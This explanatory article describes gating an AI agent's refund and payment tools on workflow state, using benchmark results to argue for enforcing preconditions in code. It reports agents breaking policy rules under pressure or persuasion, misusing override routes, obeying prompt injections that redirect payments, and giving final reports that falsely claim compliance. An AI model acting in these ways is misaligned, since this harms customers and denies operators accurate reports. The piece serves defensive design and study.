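# Gating AI agents' tools on workflow state: keeping refund and payment calls unavailable until checks succeed

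## How an agent comes to issue a refund: tools, rules and the order of steps

Many companies now let AI agents handle customer service. An agent here is a language model that can call tools and read their results in a loop. A tool is a function in the company's own software, such as one that looks up an order or pays money back. Some tools only read data, while others change records or move money. Companies have rules about when an employee or agent may use the second kind, such as only after identifying the customer and checking the refund policy. A developer can write these rules into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow them, or can build a gate, which is code outside the model that blocks a call until the required steps have succeeded.

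### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces text. It can write "I've refunded your 80 euros" and no money will have moved. The program that moves it is the runtime, ordinary software that sits between the model and the company's systems. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the Claude models. One pass through the loop goes like this:

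1. The runtime sends the model the company's instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each tool on offer.
2. The model returns either a message for the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments.
3. If it is a tool call, the runtime runs the function.
4. The runtime adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
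5. The cycle repeats until the model returns something other than a tool call.

In OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for the GPT models, a tool description is a short entry with a name, text on when and how to use the tool, and a schema for the arguments. A "strict" setting makes the model's calls fit the schema reliably, so that a refund function receives an order number and an amount. The setting constrains only the form of a call, so the model can still request a refund that nobody should pay.

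Anthropic explains that the model receives only a function's description and its result, never its code. Unless the developer includes it in the description, the model therefore has no information before the call about whether a refund function checks the company's policy before paying. A single reply can also contain several tool calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will. A model could therefore request the identity check and the refund together, before the identity check has returned a result.

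### The refund on order 4417

Suppose a customer asks for a refund of 80 euros on order 4417, which arrived 12 days ago. Under the shop's policy, customers can have a refund within 30 days of delivery, the money goes back to the original payment method, and anything above 200 euros goes to a person for a decision. The agent has four tools:

| Tool | Arguments | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
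| `authenticate_customer` | e-mail address, one-time code | customer number, or an error | reads |
| `search_policy` | search phrase | matching policy passages | reads |
| `get_order` | order number | owner, amount, delivery date, payment method | reads |
| `issue_refund` | order number, amount, payment method | confirmation | moves money |

Only a call to `issue_refund` is a state-changing call, meaning one that alters records or moves money. A correct run has four calls:

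1. `authenticate_customer`, with the address and code that the customer typed. The result is customer number 208.
2. `search_policy`, with the phrase "refund". The result is the passage with the three rules.
3. `get_order`, for order 4417. The order belongs to customer 208, cost 80 euros, went on a credit card and arrived 12 days ago.
4. `issue_refund`, for order 4417, 80 euros, to that card.

The agent could make the second and third calls in either order, but it has to issue the refund last, because every fact that justifies the refund comes from the results of the other three calls.

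One way the agent can get the order wrong is by skipping authentication. The customer opens with the order number and sounds upset, and the model reads the policy, looks up the order and issues the refund without calling `authenticate_customer`. If the person typing is customer 208, the error isn't visible, because the same 80 euros go to the same card. But if it is someone who read the order number off a parcel label, the shop has changed a customer's account at a stranger's request.

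The model may also authenticate the customer, look up the order and pay without ever retrieving the policy, relying on what its training data contained about refund policies in general. On order 4417, its guess that 30 days is normal happens to be right. But a model that guesses this way would also refund 250 euros on another order without the human decision the shop requires, or send the 80 euros to a new card because the customer asked.

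The third mistake is harder to catch because no step is missing. Customer 208 authenticates, the model retrieves the policy, and then it looks up and refunds order 4471. Two digits of the order number have been swapped, and order 4471 belongs to another customer. A checklist of "authenticated", "policy read" and "order looked up" would still be complete, because it doesn't record whether the order belongs to the customer who authenticated.

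OpenAI's guide has a piece of advice that bears on this, and its example happens to be a refund. Developers should not make the model fill in arguments that their code already knows. If the software has the order number from an earlier menu, then `submit_refund()` should take no arguments at all, and the code should supply the number. A model cannot swap the digits of a number that it never writes. (The developer still has to make sure that the number in the code's hands is one of this customer's orders.)

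### Permissive and self-enforcing tools

The code inside `issue_refund` determines what happens when a wrong call reaches the runtime. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), a study of agents that handle airline bookings, distinguishes two kinds of tool. A permissive tool runs any well-formed call, even one that policy forbids. A self-enforcing tool checks the policy itself and returns an error when a call breaks it.

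Their examples are two cancellation tools. The airline's `cancel_reservation` may check that the reservation exists and then set its status to cancelled. It doesn't check the fare class, the timing, the insurance or whether the passenger has already taken a flight, though the airline's policy might forbid the cancellation because of any of these. The retail tool checks that the order is still pending and that the reason for cancelling is valid. If either check fails, it raises an error and changes nothing.

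An agent can break a company's rules without triggering an error, because the software reports a violation only if a programmer wrote code to check for it and report it. `cancel_reservation` doesn't check fare class, so a forbidden cancellation runs through the same lines of code as a permitted one and returns the same confirmation. The model has only that confirmation to go on, so it will tell the customer that everything is done. An operator who reads the transcript afterwards sees nothing wrong either. Reddy and colleagues call this outcome a "silent wrong state". The retail tool, by contrast, returns an error, so the model can try something else.

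A permissive `issue_refund` would pay out in all three of the wrong runs on order 4417. A self-enforcing version could look up the delivery date, the amount and the card itself, so it would hardly matter whether the model had read the policy. Missing authentication is harder to catch, because the function's arguments are an order number, an amount and a payment method, none of which identifies who is in the chat. Unless the runtime passes that information in separately, even a function that checks everything else will pay a stranger's request, or customer 208's request on order 4471. A tool can therefore be self-enforcing for one rule and permissive for another, so it is more useful to ask which rules it enforces than whether it is "safe".

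### Where researchers test this

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often an agent refunds the wrong order, so they don't have to test it on real customers. These benchmarks simulate companies with invented customers, working tools and a fixed set of tasks.

The best-known benchmark for customer service is tau-bench, which Sierra, a company that builds such agents, launched in June 2024 with an airline and a shop. In each task a second language model plays the customer. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart of the benchmark, this model follows a written instruction about what the customer wants, while the agent has to resolve the request in conversation, using its tools and complying with the company's policy. One airline customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day and, if that is impossible, to cancel and rebook. The agent's policy forbids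 changing basic economy tickets, or cancelling them more than 24 hours after booking. The customer's wishes and the airline's rules are in separate prompts, so the agent has to learn what the customer wants during the conversation and apply the rules to it.

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, kept the two domains and added a third:

| Domain | Tasks | Agent's tools | Simulated records |
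|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 115 | 7 that write, 6 that read | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders |
| Airline | 50 | 6 that write, 6 that read | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations |
| Telecom | 114 | 6 that write, 7 that read | 5 plans, 9 lines, 4 customers |

In telecom, the simulated customer has its own 30 tools for actions such as turning off airplane mode on a simulated phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them.

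After the conversation, the original benchmark compares the database records with those a correct run would have left and checks whether the agent gave the customer the information the task calls for. Barres and colleagues add other possible criteria: small functions that test the final state, such as whether the phone line is connected; plain-language statements about the conversation; and a check that each expected tool call occurs somewhere in it. Each task uses its own subset of the criteria, and telecom tasks use only the test functions.

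A database check doesn't show whether the agent followed the steps in the required order. In the run on order 4417 where the agent skips authentication and the customer turns out to be genuine, the final records match the correct ones, so the run passes. The same check would catch the refund on order 4471. The success rate on such a benchmark is therefore a good measure of whether the agent made the right changes to the right records, but a poor measure of whether it was entitled to make them at the time.

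The benchmarks in this family report success as pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of *k* independent attempts. With *k* = 1 it is the ordinary success rate. To estimate it for larger *k*, researchers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and compute

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. The ratio is the fraction of those picks that contain only successes, and averaging it over the tasks gives pass^k. An agent that completes a task in four runs out of five scores 0.8 on it at *k* = 1, 0.6 at *k* = 2 and zero at *k* = 5. The measure separates agents that look alike on average. Picture one agent that always completes half of the tasks and never the rest, and another that completes every task half of the time. Both have a pass^1 of 50 percent. At *k* = 4 the steady agent still has 50 percent, and the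 erratic one has about 6. A shop that handles thousands of refunds would want to know which of the two it has.

Errors in the answer keys and the simulated customers also affect scores. Barres and colleagues had annotators review sample conversations and found that the simulated customer's error rate was 40 percent in retail and 47 percent in airline, though the rate for errors that made a task impossible was only 12 and 13 percent. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline domain uses 26 of the original 50 tasks, leaving out those whose answer keys are wrong or contradict the policy. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the March 2026 release of the benchmark family, made corrections in all three domains, many of them from outside audits. *J-tau* reports, in October 2026, that some tasks are still invalid and that the benchmark's method of combining scores overestimates some models. Small differences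 between two agents' scores are therefore somewhat unreliable, particularly when the scores come from different versions.

That 2026 release also includes *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), which moves the setting to a bank and spreads the rules over 698 documents instead of one policy document. A task requires 18.6 of these documents and 9.52 tool calls on average. In one of the 97 tasks, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the rules for that card, together with its transaction history, require the agent to cancel it. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, and the agent must find their names there before it can call them. It cannot guess the names because they end in random digits, as in `close_bank_account_7392`. Experimenters can also put the necessary documents in the prompt, which separates failures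 to find a rule from failures to apply it.

Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, write the score for one run as a product of two factors, each 0 or 1:

*r* = 1{final database = target database} · 1{required calls ⊆ calls made}.

The required calls are state-changing ones with their correct arguments. The second factor depends only on whether the agent made these calls, so neither factor depends on the order of the calls. Lim and colleagues class `log_verification`, the benchmark's identity check, as a read, so an agent could in principle skip it and still score 1. To measure the first kind of wrong refund, they therefore also use the unauthorized-write rate, which is the fraction of tasks in which a state-changing call comes before a successful `log_verification`.

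In all of these benchmarks, failures come from the agent's own mistakes or from a customer who pushes for something the rules forbid. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds an outside attacker. It is a benchmark for studying prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent will read, such as an e-mail or a web page, to try to give it new instructions. It has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks across four settings (office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking). In banking, for example, one user task is to pay the bill in a certain file, and one injection task is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gives 629 cases, of which 144 (16 × 9) are in banking.

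Fixed code also does the scoring here, by checking the agent's output and the state of the simulated accounts before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that took over the agent might take over the judge too. They report three figures instead of pass^k. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of paired cases in which it completes the user's task without any harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of paired cases in which the attacker achieves the injection's goal. An agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would also score zero on both utility measures.

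## Telling the model the order versus enforcing it

The easiest way to get the calls on order 4417 into the right sequence is to add a sentence to the shop's instructions telling the model to authenticate the customer and retrieve the refund policy before calling `issue_refund`. A good model will usually comply. A gate is still useful because the model's next call depends on much more text than this sentence, and the shop doesn't write all of it.

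### The argument for enforcement

The model's next call depends on everything the runtime has sent it, including the instructions, the conversation and the tool results. A rule is only one part of that input, and its influence varies with where it appears and what surrounds it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, such as releasing a payment that lacked one of its two signatures. On average, the models broke the rule in 4.7 percent of runs when the user stated it in the request and in 32.2 percent when the same rule was in an internal document that the task pointed to.

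Lee and colleagues then added instructions to keep going until the task was done, and sent an automatic reminder whenever the agent stopped early. The two rates rose to 8.5 and 43.6 percent. The agents had seldom overlooked the rule: in 98.3 percent of these document-rule violations, its text had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used a work tool. The shop's refund policy reaches the model in the same way, as text that `search_policy` returns. (The rates themselves are probably far higher than a shop would see, because in every task the rule and the goal were in conflict.)

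The model also reads text written by other people. Customers can type anything, and a retrieved document may contain a prompt injection. In *AgentOrca*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a second language model play a user who repeatedly tried to persuade the agent to take forbidden actions. On healthcare tasks, GPT-4o's success rate dropped from 81.7 to 53.0 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped from 51.2 to 25.6 percent. Newer models may be harder to persuade than these two from 2024, but a customer who fails can try again with a different story.

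If the tool is permissive, no later check stands between a wrong call and the money. So with instructions alone, the shop depends on the model to comply afresh at every call, and ten thousand correct refunds do nothing to prevent the next one from being wrong. If the model breaks the rule with a small probability *p* on each refund, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong refund in *n* is

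1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at one in a thousand and *n* at a thousand refunds, that is 63 percent.

A gate takes the decision about this one rule away from the model. Reddy and colleagues define it as a function

*g*(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject},

which the runtime evaluates after the model has requested a call and before the tool runs. If the result is "reject", the tool doesn't run, and the model receives a message with the reason instead of a result. A customer's story can change what the model requests, but it can't change the delivery date in the database. As long as the gate's code states the rule correctly and the records are accurate, a forbidden call through that gate cannot run.

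The guarantee covers only the call, so the model can still fail the task. After a rejection, it may try another wrong action, repeat the same request, or give up on a customer who was entitled to a refund by a slightly different route. A gate also can't supply a step the model never attempts, so it does nothing if the model ends the conversation without requesting a refund.

### SOPBench: the same rules as text and as code

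Most benchmarks for customer-service agents compare final records, so they can miss a skipped step. SOPBench, named for standard operating procedures, tests the steps themselves. Its first version, from March 2025, was called AgentOrca. Li and colleagues wrote each company's rules twice, once as text for the agent's prompt and once as code. The agent works from the text and can call any tool at any time, while the code runs alongside as the answer key.

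Each service, such as booking a driving test, has one or more conditions. They may all have to hold (the customer is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test), one of several may be enough (a correct password or a social security number), or the agent may have to check them in a fixed sequence. To make test cases, Li and colleagues varied which conditions held. With three conditions, for example, the agent should make the booking in the case where all three hold and refuse in cases where one fails.

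A run passes only if it meets three requirements:

- The agent never performed a service whose conditions did not hold.
- The final database matches the one that the coded rules produce.
- Every service call came after the verification calls it depends on.

The last requirement would catch the run on order 4417 in which the agent skips authentication and the customer happens to be genuine.

GPT-4o passed 69 percent of the first version's 663 tasks, which covered five domains, and the six other ordinary models passed between 31 and 49 percent. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before acting, passed 92 percent in healthcare, the only domain where Li and colleagues ran it. Malformed calls were rare. The most common failure was leaving out a required check or making the calls in the wrong order. *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an enlarged version with 167 tools, seven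 domains and over 900 cases. Many of the 18 models tested on it still passed only 30 to 50 percent.

The newest results come from July 2026, when Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, gave six models the bank's procedures in three forms. The first was the benchmark's own prose. For the second, a program translated the underlying rules into structured pseudo-code that pairs each condition with the way to verify it. The third used the same pseudo-code but showed the model only the part it was currently working through. These are the pass rates on 125 bank tasks:

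| Model | Prose | Structured text | One part at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6% | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

None of the three forms blocks anything, so the table shows how much better instructions can help. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved a lot, nearly all of it in refusing when it should. It refused in 69 percent of those tasks with prose, 93 percent with structured text and 100 percent when it saw one part at a time. On tasks where it should have acted, its score stayed between 72 and 77 percent. The two weakest models did much worse when they saw one part at a time, so a format that helps one model can harm another.

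The perfect refusal score is based on 86 tasks, and Yu and colleagues calculate that it is consistent with a true rate as low as 95.8 percent. They designed their system to record deviations, not prevent them, but they conclude that irreversible actions still need hard guards in the tool layer.

### Four gates on an airline's tools

SOPBench measures compliance without gates. Reddy and colleagues measured the effect of adding gates to the airline domain of τ²-Bench, where the tools are permissive. Their agent, the cheap 2024 model gpt-4o-mini, attempted each of the 50 tasks five times with gates and five times without. Without gates, 78 percent of its failures were silent, meaning that the final records were wrong but no tool had returned an error.

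Each gate was a short piece of code that could read the same records as the agent but could not change them or call another model. The gates failed open, meaning that a call went ahead if the gate's code crashed. Reddy and colleagues also audited each rejection against the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a rejection as correct if the reference solution also avoids that call, and as false if it makes the call. A gate's precision is the share of its rejections that are correct.

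| Gate | What it blocks | Rejections | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cancellation_eligibility` | cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken rule out | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| `passenger_count` | changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| `must_read_before_write` | changes to a record the agent has not read in this session | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| `baggage_allowance` | baggage changes that misprice free bags or remove bags against policy | 42 | 2 | 5% |

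The success rates were as follows, with the two further experiments at the bottom:

| Measurement | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 tasks, 5 runs each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Replication, 15 new runs each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| pass^5 | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| 26 tasks where a gate rejected a call | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| 24 tasks where no gate did | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2 as the agent | 61.2% | 71.6% |
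| Eight retail tasks | 62.5% | 57.8% |

Blocking forbidden actions helps the agent complete more tasks because many of these tasks include a request that it should refuse. Once a forbidden cancellation has gone through, the final records are wrong whatever the agent does next. If the cancellation is rejected, the records stay intact and the agent still has a chance to find the right answer.

The gain of 12.4 points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.0 to 21.2. The replication, which used new random seeds and three times as many runs, found almost the same gain. The number of tasks the agent completed in all five runs, which pass^5 measures, rose from 4 to 13. Resampling would not have achieved this in practice, because a company runs its agent once per customer and, since the failures are silent, wouldn't know which conversations to run again.

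Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where the gates rejected something, as we would expect if the gates caused it. Those tasks gained 19.2 points and make up 52 percent of the benchmark, so they account for about 10 of the 12.4 points (0.52 × 19.2). The other 24 tasks gained 5 points, which is within the range of chance. Because the gain is concentrated in tasks with rejections, it is risky to quote results from selected tasks. On eight tasks that Reddy and colleagues picked because they had many violations, the gain was 30 points.

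The audit matters because code can reliably block calls that should go through. The reference solution makes 40 of the 42 baggage changes that `baggage_allowance` rejected. An airline that deployed that gate would consistently turn away customers with valid requests.

Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement, but their removal test supports this less clearly than their wording suggests. They started with five gates (the four above and one for basic economy tickets) and removed one at a time. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by only 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points, even `passenger_count`, which had never made a false rejection. Perhaps the other gates caught some of the same cancellations, or perhaps much of this is noise, since a set of six gates did even better, at 46 percent. The 161 correct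 rejections are solid evidence that the cancellation gate blocks what it should, but it is much less certain how much each gate affects the success rate.

Two tasks show the scope of the guarantee. In task 48, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across several configurations of gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. In task 39, the gate also rejected the forbidden call each time, but the agent kept making it, didn't find a permitted alternative, and failed all five runs.

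GPT-5.2 is a far stronger agent than gpt-4o-mini, though no longer a current one, and the gates still rejected some of its calls in 43 of 250 runs. Its overall gain of 10.4 points is less certain than gpt-4o-mini's, because the confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 and nobody has replicated the result. GPT-5.2 also did worse on three tasks where gates rejected calls. Reddy and colleagues chose the gates using gpt-4o-mini, and they take this as a sign that gates that suit one model may block too much for another.

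### Would a better prompt have done as well?

The airline experiment compares gates with the benchmark's ordinary instructions. Reddy and colleagues did not test a prompt that states the same four rules more forcefully, or one that asks the model to review its plan before acting. This gap is serious because Yu and colleagues gained 16 points with one model just by restructuring the text, and Lim and colleagues reduced unauthorized writes with written skill files. *One Step at a Time* (2026) goes further. Its central hypothesis is that agents fail at procedures mainly because the instructions lack detail, and that how a model receives instructions determines how faithfully it follows them.

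Reddy and colleagues argue that prompting cannot help with task 48, since the model already has the rule and the customer has misled it about a fact. That seems too strong. The agent could read records containing the true facts, so an instruction to check them and disregard the customer's version might have saved some of those runs. Such an instruction would have the same weaknesses as any other, and nobody has measured how much of the 12.4 points it would recover.

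When a gate rejects a call, it returns a structured reason, such as that the fare doesn't allow cancellation, which the agent can use to plan its next step. Some of the gain may therefore come from timely advice rather than from the block. An experiment could separate the two by giving one group of agents the reason and another only the word "rejected". The result could guide how rejection messages are written, though the gate would block the forbidden call either way.

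Reddy and colleagues also wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks. The replication changed the random seeds but not the tasks. They looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools, rules that code can check, and customers who push against those rules, but found none. So the evidence that gates improve task success comes from one simulated airline. This evidence isn't needed to show that a correct gate blocks a forbidden call, because that follows from where the gate sits in the code.

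### Will better models comply without gates?

Some models already follow nearly all the rules they are given. In *Unfinished-Bench*, with added pressure to finish, gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7 percent of the rules in documents, while GLM 5.3 broke 1.0 percent. Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists eleven agents with policy-compliance scores from 0.78 to 0.99, and the more accurate agents mostly have higher compliance scores. A company can avoid most violations by choosing its model well, without writing any gate code.

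But an agent can complete a task without following procedure. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, measures both. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921, most often by acting without a permission they needed. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcome most often, in 81.6 percent of its runs, but broke a rule in 36 percent of these successes. GPT-5.6 Terra broke a rule in 14 percent of its successes. Across all the agents, the share of successes with a broken rule rose from 11 percent in the easiest cases to 45 percent in the hardest.

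Counts like these need some care because some broken rules matter more than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on τ²-Bench, but a common one was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which doesn't lose customers any money. The missing permissions in *BABA-Bench* are more worrying because the rule protects patients' privacy.

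The better reply to this objection is that if a model breaks a rule even once in a hundred times, the shop still has to find out which time it was, and the agent's own account may not help. Lee and colleagues examined 20 of Gemma 4 26B's violations and found that the final report falsely claimed compliance in 12. A gate requires a database lookup and no model call, so it adds little overhead even if it almost never rejects anything. The objection does hold for the gate's benefit to task success, which shrinks as the model makes fewer forbidden requests. It also holds for actions that a company can easily undo, but a low violation rate doesn't justify removing the gate for refunds to strangers.

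### Exceptions

A model given the instruction "within 30 days, unless the delay was our fault" can use the courier's messages to judge who caused the delay, which a gate that compares two dates can't do. Yu and colleagues chose not to block calls for a related reason. Customers change their minds and evidence can arrive in several valid orders, so a rigid gate may reject a proper call. The baggage gate's 40 false rejections are examples of this problem.

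If an agent can override the gate on its own judgment, the rule becomes an instruction again. Many tools in *Unfinished-Bench* had an override with written conditions for its use. Misusing it was the most common way agents broke a rule, accounting for 52 of the 178 violations whose transcripts Lee and colleagues had another model classify. In one run, Gemma 4 12B noted that the exceptional payment route was for re-sending payments that the bank had returned. The payment it was making was not one of these, but it used the route anyway.

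Passing the exception to someone with the authority to grant it works better. If order 4417 had arrived 34 days ago because the courier lost it for a week, the gate would reject the refund, and the agent could pass the case to an employee, who would record an approval that the gate can read. This is slower, and for a shop with many such cases, the delay may cost more than the occasional generous refund.

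How far the objection holds therefore depends on the rule. Authentication suits a gate well because no sensible exception would let the agent refund an unidentified person. A rule about goodwill payments, or about whether a customer's explanation is reasonable, needs someone to weigh the circumstances, and code can at most cap the amount or require approval.

### Gates and tools that already check

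If `issue_refund` already refuses orders older than 30 days, a gate with the same rule adds nothing. In the airline study's retail test, where the tools enforced their own rules, adding gates changed the number of successful runs from 40 out of 64 to 37, a difference that could be chance. Reddy and colleagues trace most of it to a mistake in their gate code, which rejected corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. Duplicating a rule can therefore introduce errors. They also found no use for a gate on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool use in which bad calls mostly produce errors. That gate checked only the form of calls and rejected nothing in 200 entries.

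Their advice is to skip the redundant gate or put the policy into the tool, and that is usually right for rules about the order itself. The check then also covers other software that uses the same tool. But a self-enforcing tool is still fixed code outside the model, so the advice doesn't weaken the argument for enforcement and only concerns whether that code belongs in the tool or in a separate gate.

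Some rules don't fit inside the tool. A payment company may own the refund function and not let the shop change it. Employees may also use the same function under different limits, in which case a built-in 200-euro ceiling would block the person who decides on larger refunds. The arguments of `issue_refund` also don't identify the customer, so the runtime has to either pass the customer number to the tool or check it in a gate.

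## What a precondition is and which rules it can express

A gate can enforce only rules that its code can check from the call's arguments, the company's records, or a log of what has already happened in the conversation.

### The definition of a gate

The airline gates of Reddy and colleagues read the call and the database. A gate on refunds also needs to know which steps have succeeded, so the general form is

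*g*(tool name, arguments, state) → {allow, block},

where the state includes both the company's records and the workflow state. Workflow state is the runtime's own record of which steps have succeeded, for whom and for what. The function always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

A precondition is a condition that must be true before the gate allows a given tool call. The idea is much older than language models. *Contract2Tool* (2026), which studies how software can learn such conditions automatically, traces it to STRIPS, an early planning system that described each action by the conditions it requires and the effects it produces. One tool's effect can satisfy another tool's precondition. For example, when `authenticate_customer` succeeds, its effect is the fact "customer 208 has authenticated", and the precondition of `issue_refund` depends on that fact.

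*ToolGate* (2026) defines a precondition as a true-or-false function of a trusted state, while *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) defines it as a function of both the state and the tool's input. Under the second definition, adding a precondition to a tool produces a new tool that has the same input and code but runs only when the precondition holds. Refunds need this definition because a condition on the state alone gives the same result for order 4417 and order 4471, unless the runtime first copies the requested order number into the state.

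### Order, binding and eligibility

The shop's policy puts three kinds of condition on a refund. An order condition requires an earlier step to have succeeded. A binding condition requires two things to belong together, such as a customer and an order. An eligibility condition requires the case to qualify for a refund.

| Kind | Conditions on a refund | Order 4417 | A call it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
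| Order | the customer has authenticated; the agent has retrieved the policy | both steps succeeded | a refund to someone who never authenticated |
| Binding | the authenticated customer owns the order; the money goes to the original payment method | customer 208 owns it; same credit card | a refund on order 4471 |
| Eligibility | delivery was at most 30 days ago; the amount is at most 200 euros or a person has approved it | 12 days; 80 euros | a refund on day 34 |

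Suppose a call asks to refund the amount *a* on order *o* to payment method *m*, and *c* is the customer who has authenticated. The gate allows the call if

authenticated(*c*) ∧ policy_read ∧ owner(*o*) = *c* ∧ method(*o*) = *m* ∧ days_since_delivery(*o*) ≤ 30 ∧ *a* ≤ price(*o*) ∧ (*a* ≤ 200 ∨ approved(*o*, *a*)),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". For 80 euros on order 4417, every part is true. For order 4471, owner(*o*) = *c* is false, which is enough to make the whole expression false.

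Binding errors like the swapped order number also occur in experiments. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a simulated customer named Sophia Hernandez asked to return a laptop from an order that belonged to Ethan Thomas. The agent, running under a system of tool-call rules called AgentSpec, authenticated her correctly and then tried to retrieve the order without checking whose it was. Its actions satisfied the rule "authenticate before looking up an order" even though she was asking for someone else's data.

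The three kinds also need different data. An order condition needs only the history of the conversation. Binding usually needs the history, the arguments and a database lookup, while the 30-day rule needs the delivery date and a clock. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts rules by what a checker has to read. Its last class contains rules about the meaning of free text, which it classifies as impossible to check this way.

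### When a fact is missing

A programmer can write the 30-day rule as a precondition (allow the refund only if delivery was at most 30 days ago) or as a prohibition (block the refund if delivery was more than 30 days ago). The two are equivalent as long as the delivery date is on record.

| Delivery date | Prohibition | Precondition |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days ago | allows | allows |
| 34 days ago | blocks | blocks |
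| missing | allows | blocks |

If the courier never reported the delivery, the records don't show whether it was more than 30 days ago. The prohibition then allows the refund call, which is called failing open, while the precondition blocks it because nothing shows that the delivery was at most 30 days ago, which is called failing closed. Failing closed is usually better for refunds, because it is much easier for an employee to look up the date and release the money later than to get it back from a stranger.

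A precondition also blocks legitimate calls when nobody records the fact it checks for. In an extreme example, Kekatos and colleagues checked recorded runs of GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, against five general rules. Each rule required approval before a class of risky action, such as moving money. The recordings contain no approvals, so the condition could never be met. The rules fired on 70.1 percent of the successful attacks, but also on 36 of 123 runs with no attack (29.3 percent). In banking, where ordinary tasks often involve payments, they fired on 79.2 percent of the harmless runs.

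With no approvals on record, a rule that requires one bans the action, and Kekatos and colleagues note that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. They replayed old runs instead of gating a working agent, so the figures count calls that a gate would have blocked, not tasks that failed. A shop that adds "a person has approved it" to its refund gate also has to build the screen where that person records the approval, or the gate will block every refund.

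### Rules about what happened earlier

"The customer has authenticated" is too weak if the customer can log out again. The shop probably wants this rule: whenever the agent calls `issue_refund`, authentication has succeeded earlier and no logout has followed. Temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time, has a compact way of writing it:

G( refund → ( ¬logout S auth ) ).

G means "at every step", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". S means "since", and *A* S *B* is true at a step if *B* has happened and *A* has held at every step after it. Here auth means that `authenticate_customer` returned a customer number, so a failed attempt doesn't count.

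This version covers only the order of events. To add the binding condition, the formula needs variables for the order and the customer:

G ∀*o* ( refund(*o*) → ∃*c* ( owner(*o*, *c*) ∧ ( ¬logout(*c*) S auth(*c*) ) ) ).

In words, for every refund on an order *o*, there must be a customer *c* who owns *o*, has authenticated and hasn't logged out since. Some logics also put time limits on the operators, which would let the shop require authentication within the last 15 minutes.

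Plain temporal logic works with facts that are true or false and has no direct way to add up amounts, so a limit of 500 euros in refunds per customer per month is awkward to write in it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that error rates over a rolling window similarly need a richer logic or a special encoding. Gates are less limited than the notation because ordinary gate code can keep a running total.

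The runtime can check the logout rule during a conversation with a small automaton, which is a machine with a fixed set of states and a table of moves between them. This way, it doesn't have to reread everything that has happened. The automaton needs only two states, "out" and "in", and starts in "out".

| State | Authentication succeeds | Logout | `issue_refund` | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
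| out | go to "in" | stay | no move: block | stay |
| in | stay | go to "out" | allow and stay | stay |

Here are one good and one bad sequence:

| Step | Good sequence | State after | Bad sequence | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | authentication succeeds | in | authentication succeeds | in |
| 2 | `search_policy` | in | `search_policy` | in |
| 3 | `get_order` | in | `get_order` | in |
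| 4 | `issue_refund` | in (refund runs) | logout | out |
| 5 | | | `issue_refund` | blocked |

A checklist with a box for "authenticated" would have allowed the second refund, because authentication succeeded at step 1. The automaton blocks it because the logout changed the automaton's state back to "out". That state records only whether someone is logged in, not whether that person is customer 208. To check the binding condition, the runtime also has to store the customer number and compare it with the owner of the order.

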